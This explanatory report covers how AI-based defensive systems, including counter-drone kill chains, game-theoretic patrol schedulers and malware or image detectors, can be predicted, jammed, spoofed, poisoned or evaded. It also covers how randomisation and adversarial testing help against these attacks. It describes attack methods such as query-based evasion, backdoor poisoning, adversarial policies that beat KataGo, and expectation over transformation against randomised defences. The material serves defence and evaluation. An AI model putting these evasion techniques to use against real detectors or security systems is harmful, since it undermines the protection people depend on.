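# Making AI-based security and defence systems harder to predict, jam, blind and hack

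## What is a defensive AI system, and how can an adversary predict or blind it?

A defensive AI system is one that uses machine learning or automated planning to detect threats, track them or allocate a response. Armed forces use such systems against drones and missiles, border agencies and police use them to watch fences and plan patrols, and network defenders use them to catch malicious software. An adversary can study a system until its behaviour becomes predictable, interfere with or destroy its sensors, or tamper with its software and training data.

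### Four stages of an air-base defence

Defending an air base against small drones is a convenient example, because several countries are now building systems to do it. In August 2026 Norway had a new autonomous system at an air base that can detect, identify and neutralise small drones, according to TechRadar's *Norway activates its first autonomous counter-drone system*. A few days later, *Forsvaret ruster sig efter panik* (Lindqvist, 2026) described an AI-driven system that the Danish armed forces hope will quickly spot and shoot down drones. The forces say unidentified drones flew undisturbed through Danish airspace the year before.

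Militaries call the steps from first detection to destruction a kill chain. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American airpower think tank, divides it into four links (detect, track, identify, defeat), while *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) divides it into six. Dividing the chain into sensing, detection and tracking, decision, and response helps show what an adversary can attack.

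Sensors turn energy into measurements. Radar is an active sensor. It emits radio waves and measures their reflections, which gives accurate positions at long range but also reveals where the radar is. Passive sensors only receive. Microphones pick up motor noise, radio receivers pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, and cameras pick up light or heat. Passive sensors are harder for an enemy to find but usually less precise, and each has its own weakness. A radio receiver cannot detect a preprogrammed drone that transmits nothing, and a camera works poorly in fog. Radar has trouble with small drones because they fly low and slowly, some have Styrofoam airframes, and they can look like birds on a screen.

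At the detection and tracking stage, software has to tell drones from birds and join successive detections into a track. Much of the system's machine learning and sensor fusion (combining several sensors' readings into one estimate) happens at this stage. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe a typical sequence in which a microphone or radio receiver detects something, and its reading directs a radar, or a camera with a laser rangefinder, towards the spot. The second sensor then confirms that the object is a hostile drone and locates it precisely enough to aim at.

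The decision stage determines whether the track is hostile and what to do about it. Even after an early detection, defenders probably have only minutes to classify the drone, warn the base and direct weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defeating the Drones*. The Mitchell Institute puts the cost of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone, at roughly $35,000 and that of a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor missile at about $3.7 million, so a defender who always uses the missile is easy to exhaust. Where no operator could react fast enough, the machine may act alone, as the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system already does in some situations.

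The response that follows can be jamming the drone's radio link, firing guns or missiles, sending up an interceptor drone, or telling people to take cover.

A detector can raise an alarm over something harmless (a false alarm) or fail to raise one for a threat (a missed detection). Most detectors compute a score for each object and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Harmless objects usually far outnumber threats, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. For example, if a radar picks up 1,000 birds and one drone in a day, a detector that mislabels only 1 percent of the birds produces ten false alarms for a single real drone, and the crew may respond more slowly to the next alarm. Intrusion detectors have the same problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards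 institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) add that trying to keep both error rates very low makes models more vulnerable to attack.

People can also miss a threat that sensors have detected. At Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, radar detected an incoming drone attack. The soldiers in the operations centre, distracted by a returning friendly drone, did not recognise the tracks as a threat. The attack killed three soldiers and injured another 70.

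Other systems share all or part of this chain. Border surveillance has the same four stages, spread along a line of cameras, radars and ground sensors, with a patrol as the response. Patrol scheduling software decides which guards go where and when. It consists almost entirely of the decision stage, so there is little to jam, and the main danger is that someone learns the timetable. Malware and intrusion detectors monitor files, programs and network traffic, and respond by blocking or isolating threats. Autonomous vehicles such as self-driving cars are not defensive systems as such, but they have a similar chain, from sensors through perception and tracking to planning and control. Researchers have published a great deal on attacks against them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), analysed 121 papers on such attacks.

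### The adversary's routes

An adversary's easiest method is to watch the system. Someone who sees guards pass a gate at the same hour every night has defeated the decision stage without touching it. The Mitchell Institute reports that drone operators on both sides in Ukraine have learned to avoid flying over fixed ground radars, which delays detection of their drones. An attacker can also probe software by submitting inputs, noting which ones the detector flags, and adjusting. Vassilev and colleagues observe that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to get past a classifier, so letting anyone query a detector gives attackers a lot of information.

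Jamming overwhelms a wanted signal with interference. An adversary can jam a radar to disrupt the sensing stage, or jam the radio links between a sensor, the operations centre and an interceptor to cut the stages off from one another. Defenders also use jamming because it is one of the cheaper ways to stop a remotely piloted drone, but the Mitchell Institute warns that a base's own jammers, radars and radios can interfere with each other.

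Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. This may be harder for an operator to notice than jamming, which leaves a gap in the sensor data. Zhang and colleagues trace how a car could brake for a nonexistent vehicle registered by its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. To make the car brake at once, the false vehicle would have to appear very close, which is technically difficult. An attacker could avoid that difficulty with a false vehicle that appears further away, persists and seems to move. The tracking software gives it a track, the prediction software extends the track into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard.

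An adversary can also destroy the sensors. Land-based radars are valuable targets, and their emissions reveal their location. On 24 March 2026 a small Iranian drone destroyed a Sentinel air-defence radar at Victory Base in Iraq, and in the same month Iran destroyed a much larger AN/TPY-2 radar in Jordan, according to the Mitchell Institute.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. The sensor measures the input correctly, but the detection stage misinterprets the measurement. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames. Laboratory versions usually involve a good deal of mathematics, but real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain,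 the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple edits such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

Data poisoning corrupts a model by tampering with its training data, so the detection stage is faulty before the system runs. The earliest known cases involved security tools, first software that wrote signatures for computer worms (2006), then spam filters (2008). In a backdoor attack, which is one type of poisoning, the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker planted during training. An air base faces a similar risk if its acoustic and radio sensors rely on libraries of known drone signatures, because anyone who can edit a library can change what the sensors identify as a drone.

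The remaining route is ordinary computer intrusion into the software or communications, which can reach any of the four stages. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of failures in computer-controlled machines, sorts disturbances by their origin, the layer they hit and their effect. One easily overlooked effect is on timing. An intruder can delay messages without falsifying any reading, and a gun that receives old positions will aim at where the drone used to be.

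### What the attacker knows

How well any of these routes works depends on what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary has full knowledge of the model, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the adversary has little or no knowledge of the model, but may still be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat.

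Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong and defend it as a test against the worst case. It is more realistic than it sounds, because an attacker who cannot see a model can train a substitute, craft adversarial examples against the substitute and try them on the real system, where they may well still work. Secret designs also leak. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* lists mistakes, espionage, capture and reverse engineering as ways that enemies obtain cipher systems, and all four apply equally to a radar or a drone.

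### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six principles for military cipher systems. The second was that a system must not depend on secrecy, so that it causes no trouble if the enemy steals it. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Under this principle, designers can still keep a design secret, but they should plan as if it had already leaked.

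Petitcolas draws a more general rule from it: every secret is a point where a system could break, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. An owner can change a key quickly, but has to build a new design if a secret one gets out. Relying on a hidden design is called security through obscurity.

In a physical defence, a random draw can serve as the key. Suppose a base has three gates and one patrol. If the patrol follows a secret rota, an attacker who steals the rota, or works it out by watching, knows where the guards will be on every future night. If the commander instead draws a gate by lot each evening, with equal chances, an attacker who knows the whole procedure still runs a one-in-three risk of meeting the patrol each night. A plan that chooses among actions at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, is called a mixed strategy. Even if the attacker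 knows the probabilities, the commander only has to keep each night's draw secret until that night is over.

The comparison with ciphers is imperfect. A good cipher has too many possible keys to guess, whereas this base has only three gates, and an attacker willing to accept a one-in-three risk will attack anyway. Cryptographers can also often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so a detector's security still has to be assessed by testing.

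Obscurity still has some value. Camouflage, decoys and undisclosed radar positions all slow the enemy down, but each loses its value once the enemy discovers it. Sensors that move come closer to Kerckhoffs's standard. The Mitchell Institute favours airborne radars partly because they keep moving, so an adversary cannot learn their position in advance. The defender still relies on keeping the position secret, but it changes with every flight, provided the flights do not follow a routine.

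### What would show that a defence works

A system said to withstand attack may be robust, meaning that it maintains its performance under attack or in bad conditions, or resilient, meaning that it continues at a reduced level after damage and then recovers. A radar that still detects drones at its usual range while being jammed is robust. A base that loses the radar, carries on with microphones, cameras and a shorter warning time, and has a replacement running the next day is resilient. A defence can have one quality without the other. For example, even a highly jam-resistant radar leaves a base blind if it is the only sensor and a drone hits it. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue for resilience because they judge that even the US military will not shoot down every drone. Bulusu adds that operators must be able to see why a failure happened, or they will build it into the next system.

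Whichever of the two a designer claims, the evidence for it needs a stated adversary, a comparison without the defence, and a measured outcome.

Specifying the adversary means stating what the attacker knows, what the attacker can do, and whether the attack was adapted to the defence. Defences against adversarial examples have repeatedly looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, which is why Vassilev and colleagues insist on testing with strong adaptive attacks. Military testing has a similar problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell complain that the Pentagon often tests counter-drone prototypes against unrealistic imitations of enemy drones, which gives it false confidence. DARPA's *SABER*, a US military programme for red-teaming AI, is based on the view that the operational security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

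A tester wants to compare the same attack, in the same conditions, with and without the defence, because the number of attacks can change for reasons unrelated to it. A quiet month after a base installs a new system proves little, as the enemy may have run short of drones or picked another target.

The outcome has to be measured far enough down the chain from sensor input to mission result. Zhang and colleagues stress that an attack that fools one component does not necessarily harm the vehicle, because sensor fusion or later software may filter out the error. Similarly, a classifier that resists altered images does not make a base safer if the attacker can jam the link behind it. In Bulusu's terms, a fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of the world, and a failure occurs when errors break a safety or mission requirement. Faults are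 the easiest to count in a laboratory, but a base commander needs to know about failures, which means knowing how many drones got through, the rate of false alarms, and how many minutes' warning the system gave.

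## How can patrols and other defensive decisions be made hard to predict?

Choosing which gate to guard at random each night solves the problem of the leaked rota, but the gates should rarely have equal chances of being chosen. Some lead to more valuable things than others, and an attacker who knows the chances are equal will pick the gate that leads to the most valuable target. From 2007 on, several US security agencies adopted software from the University of Southern California that uses game theory to calculate the odds.

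### The Stackelberg security game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. In the security version, the defender leads by committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses among possible defences at random with set probabilities. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then attacks the target with the highest expected payoff, without knowing which defence has been chosen that night.

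Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker. A guarded target yields nothing, and whatever the attacker gains the defender loses (a zero-sum game). If the guard stands at the first target with probability p, an attack there yields 10(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second yields 4p. Raising p makes the first target less attractive and the second more so. The defender does best where the two are equal:

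10(1 − p) = 4p, so p = 5/7.

Either attack then yields 20/7, or about 2.9. A guard who always stands at the first target concedes 4, because the attacker takes the second. A guard who tosses a fair coin concedes 5, because the first target is unguarded half the time. Randomising with the wrong probabilities can therefore be worse than not randomising. In this game, randomising beats the fixed plan only if the guard is at the first target more than 60 percent of the time.

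When the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the defender can even gain from being watched. *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues) describes a small game in which the leader gets a payoff of 3 if both sides move at the same time. If the leader openly commits to a coin toss between two actions, the follower changes its reply and the leader gets 4.5. Committing to a single action is riskier, and in rock, paper, scissors it guarantees a loss. But *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) notes a proof that having the option of committing to a mixed strategy, such as the coin toss, never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium.

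### Attackers who make mistakes

The basic model assumes an attacker who always finds the best target. Real people misjudge odds, and the quantal response model allows for this. It assumes that attackers choose better targets more often, but not always. If attacking target i brings an expected payoff of Uᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ),

where the sum runs over all targets. The parameter lambda (λ) sets how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice concentrates on the best target. Against the coin-tossing guard above, the two targets are worth 5 and 2 to the attacker. An attacker with λ = 0.5 picks the better one 82 percent of the time, and one with λ = 1.5 does so 99 percent of the time.

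This changes the best plan. Against an attacker with λ = 0.5, the guard should be at the first target about 78 percent of the time instead of 71 percent, which cuts the expected loss from 2.86 to 2.76. The extra protection helps because a careless attacker will sometimes go for the more valuable target even when it has the lower expected payoff. The gain is small in this game but can be larger with more targets.

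Laboratory evidence supports the quantal response model. In experiments reported in *Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System* (An et al., 2013), paid volunteers chose one of eight targets to attack, knowing the exact probability that each had a guard. The experiments used seven sets of payoffs, with 40 attackers for each. In all seven, plans based on quantal response did better than plans that assumed perfect rationality, and the difference was statistically significant in five. However, volunteers playing for about $14 may behave differently from terrorists. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld et al., 2010) raises this limitation about laboratory studies of security in general.

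### ARMOR and IRIS

ARMOR began scheduling vehicle checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, and patrols with sniffer dogs that November. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using a related program, IRIS, on a limited scale in October 2009 to assign marshals to international flights. Both programs solve a Stackelberg game that allows for several types of attacker, such as smugglers and terrorists, with different aims.

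*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues) illustrates the method with three possible checkpoints, A, B and C, and enough officers for two. A and B protect valuable targets and C does not. The software might give the pair A and B a probability of 70 percent and each of the other pairs 15 percent, then draw one at random. Officers can override the draw, for instance if they have a tip-off. But if they forbid C, the only possible pair is A and B, and the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR warns users about some such overrides but does not block them. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice the police did not change its schedules.

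The airport police had previously rotated their checkpoints among five roads in a cycle with some random changes, and never used the same one two days running. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on one road therefore knew that road would be clear the next day. Jain and colleagues simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. The attacker could exploit both a strict cycle and a random schedule with the no-repeats rule, and ARMOR's schedules did better than either.

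They also calculated that three dog teams placed by the game-theoretic method would protect the terminals better than six placed with equal probability, with average scores of 1.11 and −1.47. But both scores come from the model and depend on its assumptions about what each terminal is worth and how attackers choose a target.

Results from the airport itself are harder to interpret. Police at checkpoints found 4 drug-related offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. Jain and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the number of checkpoints also varied. Taylor and colleagues explain that the police used to staff one checkpoint a day, and a bigger security budget later let them staff several. With more checkpoints, the police would find more drugs under almost any schedule.

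A proper field study would have to alternate the old and new methods for perhaps six months to a year, while traffic, the economy and the number of attackers stayed the same. Attackers would also be responding to a mixture of the two methods. The study still could not count the attacks that people planned and abandoned, and deterring those attacks may be the main benefit of a good patrol.

### PROTECT in Boston harbour

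An and colleagues give the most detailed description of PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard has used to schedule boat patrols in Boston since April 2011. It models a defender who chooses a patrol and an attacker who chooses a target. The researchers first treated every target as a separate stop, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the plans seemed to leave crews too little discretion. So they grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas.

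Each patrol is a loop that starts and ends at the base and fits within a time limit. In each area the crew either passes through or does something more thorough, and longer activities have a better chance of catching an attacker. If an activity works with probability A, the defender's payoff when someone attacks that target is

A × (reward for stopping the attack) + (1 − A) × (penalty if it succeeds).

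With an even chance of success, a reward of 150 and a penalty of −50, the expected payoff is 50. Risk analysts at a contractor set the real rewards and penalties based on estimates of economic damage and loss of life.

The number of possible loops grows quickly, so the software merges loops that cover the same areas with the same activities and discards any that are clearly worse than another loop. For 90-minute patrols, this cut the memory needed from 540 to 20 megabytes. After solving the smaller game, the software draws a combination of areas and activities according to the calculated probabilities. It then picks the route and the starting hour at random, with each option equally likely. In a sample schedule, the boat leaves at 3 p.m. one day and at 3 a.m. the next.

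The designers also had to choose λ without data on how terrorists pick targets in Boston. With the harbour's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always picks the best target. The Coast Guard's experts on terrorist behaviour advised allowing for a broad range, so the team settled on 0.5 to 4. They calculated plans for different values of λ and tested each plan against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly over that range. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the best average result, which makes it a hedge against not knowing how attackers behave. An and colleagues say that choosing λ remains complex.

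Crews do not always carry out the plan, because the Coast Guard may call a boat away to another job. To test for this, the researchers randomly shifted the probability of covering each target by up to 0.1, and then by up to 0.2. Both the λ = 1.5 plan and a plan for a perfectly rational attacker did worse, but the λ = 1.5 plan still did better than the other against every type of attacker they tried. This is because a plan for a perfectly rational attacker usually makes several targets equally attractive, so a small deviation can make one of them a better choice, whereas the λ = 1.5 plan typically has only one weakest target. In the two-target game, for example, the 5/7 plan makes both targets equally attractive. If the guard is at the first target 61 percent of the time instead of 71, an attacker who notices gets 3.9 instead of 2.9.

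Before PROTECT, patrols in the harbour peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and the most valuable targets did not consistently get the most visits. Under PROTECT, patrols were no longer scarce on any day, and the valuable targets got steady coverage. Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, an account from the Coast Guard's side, reports that the 60-day pilot exceeded the required number of visits without extra crews or boat hours.

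A Coast Guard team of mock attackers also assessed the port from the viewpoint of a group linked to al-Qaeda, and judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before. Crews reported more illegal activity than before, and one comment from the port's businesses was that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time".

This is good evidence that the patrols became less regular, but weak evidence that the port became safer. There was no control group, such as a similar port that kept its old schedules. The mock attackers also gave the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol when the new schedules came in, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to the two together. The mock attackers had influenced PROTECT's design, so their verdict was not independent. The crews may also have been trying harder. The admiral in charge of the district praised "invigorated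 boatcrews", which one might expect in the early months of a prominent project, whatever the schedule.

Some users complained that the schedules did not look random. One objected that the boats kept returning to the same area, but the software was right to send them there because that area was worth roughly ten times as much as the ones they seldom visited. Another noticed that no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days and asked whether the program was broken. If each day's starting hour is chosen independently from all 24 with equal chances, any given hour has about an 8 percent chance of never coming up in 60 days, and on average about two hours will be missing. The gaps were therefore normal, but the researchers had to prepare a layman's briefing on probability to explain them. Without it, a sensible officer might have spread the starting hours evenly to fix the schedule, which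 would have made it easier to predict.

The Coast Guard extended the schedules to New York in 2012, and then to the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (2013). This shows that the Coast Guard found the schedules usable, but it isn't evidence that they improve safety.

### The Los Angeles transit trials

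*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, by Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, reports the results of a trial with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department that was closer to an experiment. In July and August 2013, pairs of officers checked tickets on the 22-station Blue Line for up to two hours a day. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and schedules in which each possible move was equally likely on 10 days. The officers did not know which kind they had.

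| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedules | Equal-probability schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Passengers caught (warnings, citations and arrests) | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Officers caught about 60 percent more people with the game-theoretic schedules than with the equal-probability ones, a statistically significant difference. They could also ask to go somewhere more promising, which they did eight times with the equal-probability schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. The equal-probability schedules therefore did worse even with some help from the officers' judgment.

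But the catch rate per passenger was almost identical, at 16.0 and 15.7 percent. The game-theoretic schedules caught more people because they sent officers to busier trains and stations, where they could check more passengers. This benefit came from the weighting and had little to do with unpredictability. A fixed post at the busiest station might have caught just as many people in the short run, but the researchers acknowledge that they had no time to test one. Three weeks was also too short for passengers to learn the pattern and adapt. The trial therefore shows that well-weighted randomness beats badly weighted randomness, as in the two-target game, but not how much randomness itself adds.

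It also tested a way to handle interruptions. Officers often fall behind schedule because they stop to write a citation or help someone. In simulations of another Los Angeles line, a 5 percent probability of delay raised predicted fare evasion from 11 to 74 percent if officers abandoned the schedule after the first interruption. Evasion barely rose if they had a plan that specified what to do next from any station at any time. In the field trial, officers carried this plan on a smartphone and asked for new instructions after a delay, which they did 18 times with the game-theoretic schedules.

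*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports two further tests. In a counter-terrorism exercise, 80 officers in 23 teams covered ten stations, first using schedules written by people and then using schedules from the software, for three hours each. Observers filled in a questionnaire about security every half hour, and rated the software's schedules higher on 11 of 12 statements. The officers had already practised for three hours before using the software's schedules, which could explain some of the difference. The observers also rated how secure a station seemed, not whether an attacker would have got through. The other test was a two-day trial of patrols against ordinary crime, which led to five citations and two arrests. It had no comparison group, so it shows only that officers could follow the schedules.

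### Why the evidence has grown slowly

*Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) reports that little has been published in recent years on random strategies for physical security. It also discusses an objection to searching people in proportion to how suspicious they seem. Guards who do this keep searching the same innocent people, and searching everyone with equal probability can work better than some weighted schemes. The objection may matter less at a stadium, where a person who was harmless last week could be a threat today. The objection also concerns people whom guards search repeatedly, whereas the patrol programs weight places by what an attacker could gain there.

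Outside researchers also struggle to test these systems because agencies keep the estimated value of each target secret. *GUARD* (2025) instead builds realistic test games from public data, such as records of animal movements for patrols against poachers, and population or infrastructure data for protecting cities. Researchers can use these games to compare algorithms on the same problems, but the games cannot show how real poachers or terrorists respond.

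The whole plan depends on the secret values. If the second target in the example is really worth 8, not 4, the defender concedes 5.7 under the 5/7 plan, more than the 5 they would concede by flipping a fair coin. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the payoffs can alter the best schedule arbitrarily. In the one check they describe, they quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack. ARMOR's schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. But that check scaled all the losses together, and an error about which target matters most would be more damaging.

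### Policies that an enemy can practise against

Patrol planners can list their options and calculate the worst case, but a system that allocates interceptors against a drone swarm may face far too many situations for that. Its designers may instead train a policy, which is a rule (usually a neural network) that picks an action in each situation. A common method is self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The board game Go is a good test of whether this happens in practice, because Go programs play far better than any human.

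In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training an opponent purely to beat a frozen copy of it. The opponent could submit any board position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not look inside the network. An attacker could do the same with a bought or captured copy of a system.

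The researchers' first opponent beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers added a rule against such passes, which stopped the trick completely. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

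The second opponent won 97 percent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo was set to search enough to play well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 percent of games. Training the opponent took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the opponent lost to amateurs, because it had learned little except how to exploit one program's mistakes.

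In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfectly adapted opponent can gain against it than against the best strategy. This is easy to calculate in the two-target game. The fair coin concedes 5 and the best plan concedes 2.86, so the coin's exploitability is 2.14. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can do the same calculation for KataGo. Training an opponent to beat KataGo gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, and if that opponent fails, a better one may still exist.

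KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the dangerous ring. By May 2023, the old opponent won none of 50 games against one version. But after more training against the repaired program, the opponent used a slight variation of the same trick to win 47 percent of its games at the superhuman setting.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three kinds of repair by training new opponents against each repaired program. The first was KataGo's own approach, which by then had run for much longer. The second was an arms race in which the researchers alternately trained the program and its attacker for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

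| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder, but all of the repaired programs still lost often. After the nine rounds, the program beat every earlier attacker at normal settings. A new attacker, trained with under 5 percent of the program's computing power, still won 81 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move. When the program examined 4,096, the same attacker won only 4 percent. More search helps, but a defence with seconds to respond may not have time for it.

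Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack but difficult to defend against adaptive ones. Trained policies therefore need testing against adaptive attacks, just as detectors do. High average performance does not replace this testing, since the programs they studied were superhuman and still vulnerable.

The win rates may not carry over directly to an air base. An attacker in Go can easily play millions of practice games and always sees the whole board. Someone attacking a base would need a copy of its software and a realistic simulation of its sensors, and could not repeat a failed raid at will. Wang and colleagues' attacking program also won only 6.1 and 3.5 percent of games against two other Go programs when it had no further training. But keeping the software secret gives limited protection, because people can learn a weakness too. One of the researchers, an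 expert Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without computer help.

Would it help to add some randomness to the program's choices? Probably not much, if it misjudges the position in the first place. A program that believes its ring of stones is safe will choose among moves that all leave the ring in danger. Randomness protects a patrol because the planner has already worked out what an attacker could gain from each option. (Whether it can protect a classifier is a separate question.)

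Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks. Finding these attacks is the bottleneck, as it took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They also suggest training methods that maintain a whole population of strategies or aim more directly at an unexploitable one, as researchers have done for poker and the board game Stratego. Another option is to keep updating the policy in service, so that the enemy is always practising against an old version. The updates would have to be substantial, though. KataGo's developers had trained its May 2024 version on positions from two of the latest attacks, and it still lost most of its games to an opponent adapted from an attacker a year older.

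## Does randomness also protect detectors and computer networks?

A random patrol works because the attacker has to choose a gate before learning where the guards are, and no gate is unguarded every night. Designers have tried to protect detectors in the same way, by making attackers prepare a file or image without knowing exactly how the detector will process it. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, for example, Yang (2018) added randomness to both the training and the use of spam filters and intrusion detectors.

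A detector can use randomness in three main ways. It can change each input at random before classifying it, choose at random among several models, or use randomised smoothing, which means classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking a vote.

### Random changes to the input

An attacker with a copy of the model usually makes an adversarial example by computing a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error most, then repeats the process. If the detector rescales or shifts every image at random, the gradient changes each time, so a step that raises the error under one random transformation may not do so under the next.

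*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested several defences of this kind. One enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position within a blank border. The designers' strongest attack on this defence reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8 percent on images it had originally classified correctly. The designers thought an attack that covered many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible".

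But an attacker doesn't need to cover them all. Expectation over transformation is a method that looks for the change δ to an image x that causes the greatest average error over the detector's random transformations t:

maximise over δ: average over t of error(f(t(x + δ))),

where f is the classifier and δ has to stay small. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few random draws at each step. With this method, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten out of ten fresh draws.

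Two other defences failed in the same way. One dropped random pixels or rebuilt the image from patches of clean images, and its accuracy fell from over 60 percent in its designers' tests to zero. The other switched off random parts of the neural network. Its designers had tested it only against a single-step attack, and averaging over ten random draws per step also reduced its accuracy to zero.

The comparison with patrols does not hold for detectors, because an intruder can't go through three gates at once, but a single image can mislead a detector at almost every size and position. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore warns that even an exponentially large number of random states may not make a detector much harder to attack. It advises testers to switch the randomness off first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the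 defence works.

Randomness helps more against an attacker who can only submit inputs and read the model's scores, because noise in the scores hides which changes are working. The attacker can respond by submitting each input several times and averaging the scores. In tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), attacks that averaged in this way succeeded almost 80 percent of the time against random noise in the input, and 70 percent of the time against noise in the model's outputs or internal features. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the output scores by a random factor, cut the attacker's success rate by about 45 percent or more. Averaging over ten repeats also raised the attacker's query limit from 1,000 to 10,000, which helps a defender who limits or monitors queries.

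### Repeated attempts

A random detector has another weakness, which Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Suppose a malicious file has a 10 percent chance of getting past the detector on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

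1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 65 percent after ten attempts and 90 percent after 22. A detector without randomness gives the same file the same answer every time. If it misses 10 out of 100 malicious files, it will still miss only those 10 when the attacker sends all 100 again, whereas about 65 would get past the random detector within ten attempts.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses by failing. The sender of a rejected email loses almost nothing, but an attacker whose drone raid fails loses a drone and alerts the base. Repetition can even favour the defender when a single detection is enough. If a camera has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a drone in each frame, it will almost certainly detect the drone within ten frames. But if the attacker has optimised the drone's markings until they work in 99 percent of random draws, the drone will go undetected in all ten frames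 90 percent of the time.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three well-known random defences needed their randomness, by making each one reuse the same noise for every input. Randomised smoothing lost nothing once it used about five noisy copies per image, and a defence that adds noise and then cleans up the image with an energy-based model performed almost identically. The third defence cleans up images with a diffusion model (the kind used in image generators), and its accuracy under attack fell from 88 to 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Accuracy was 83 percent with two alternating patterns, and the loss disappeared with three. Most of the protection therefore came from the averaging or the cleaning, and little from unpredictability.

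### Choosing a model at random

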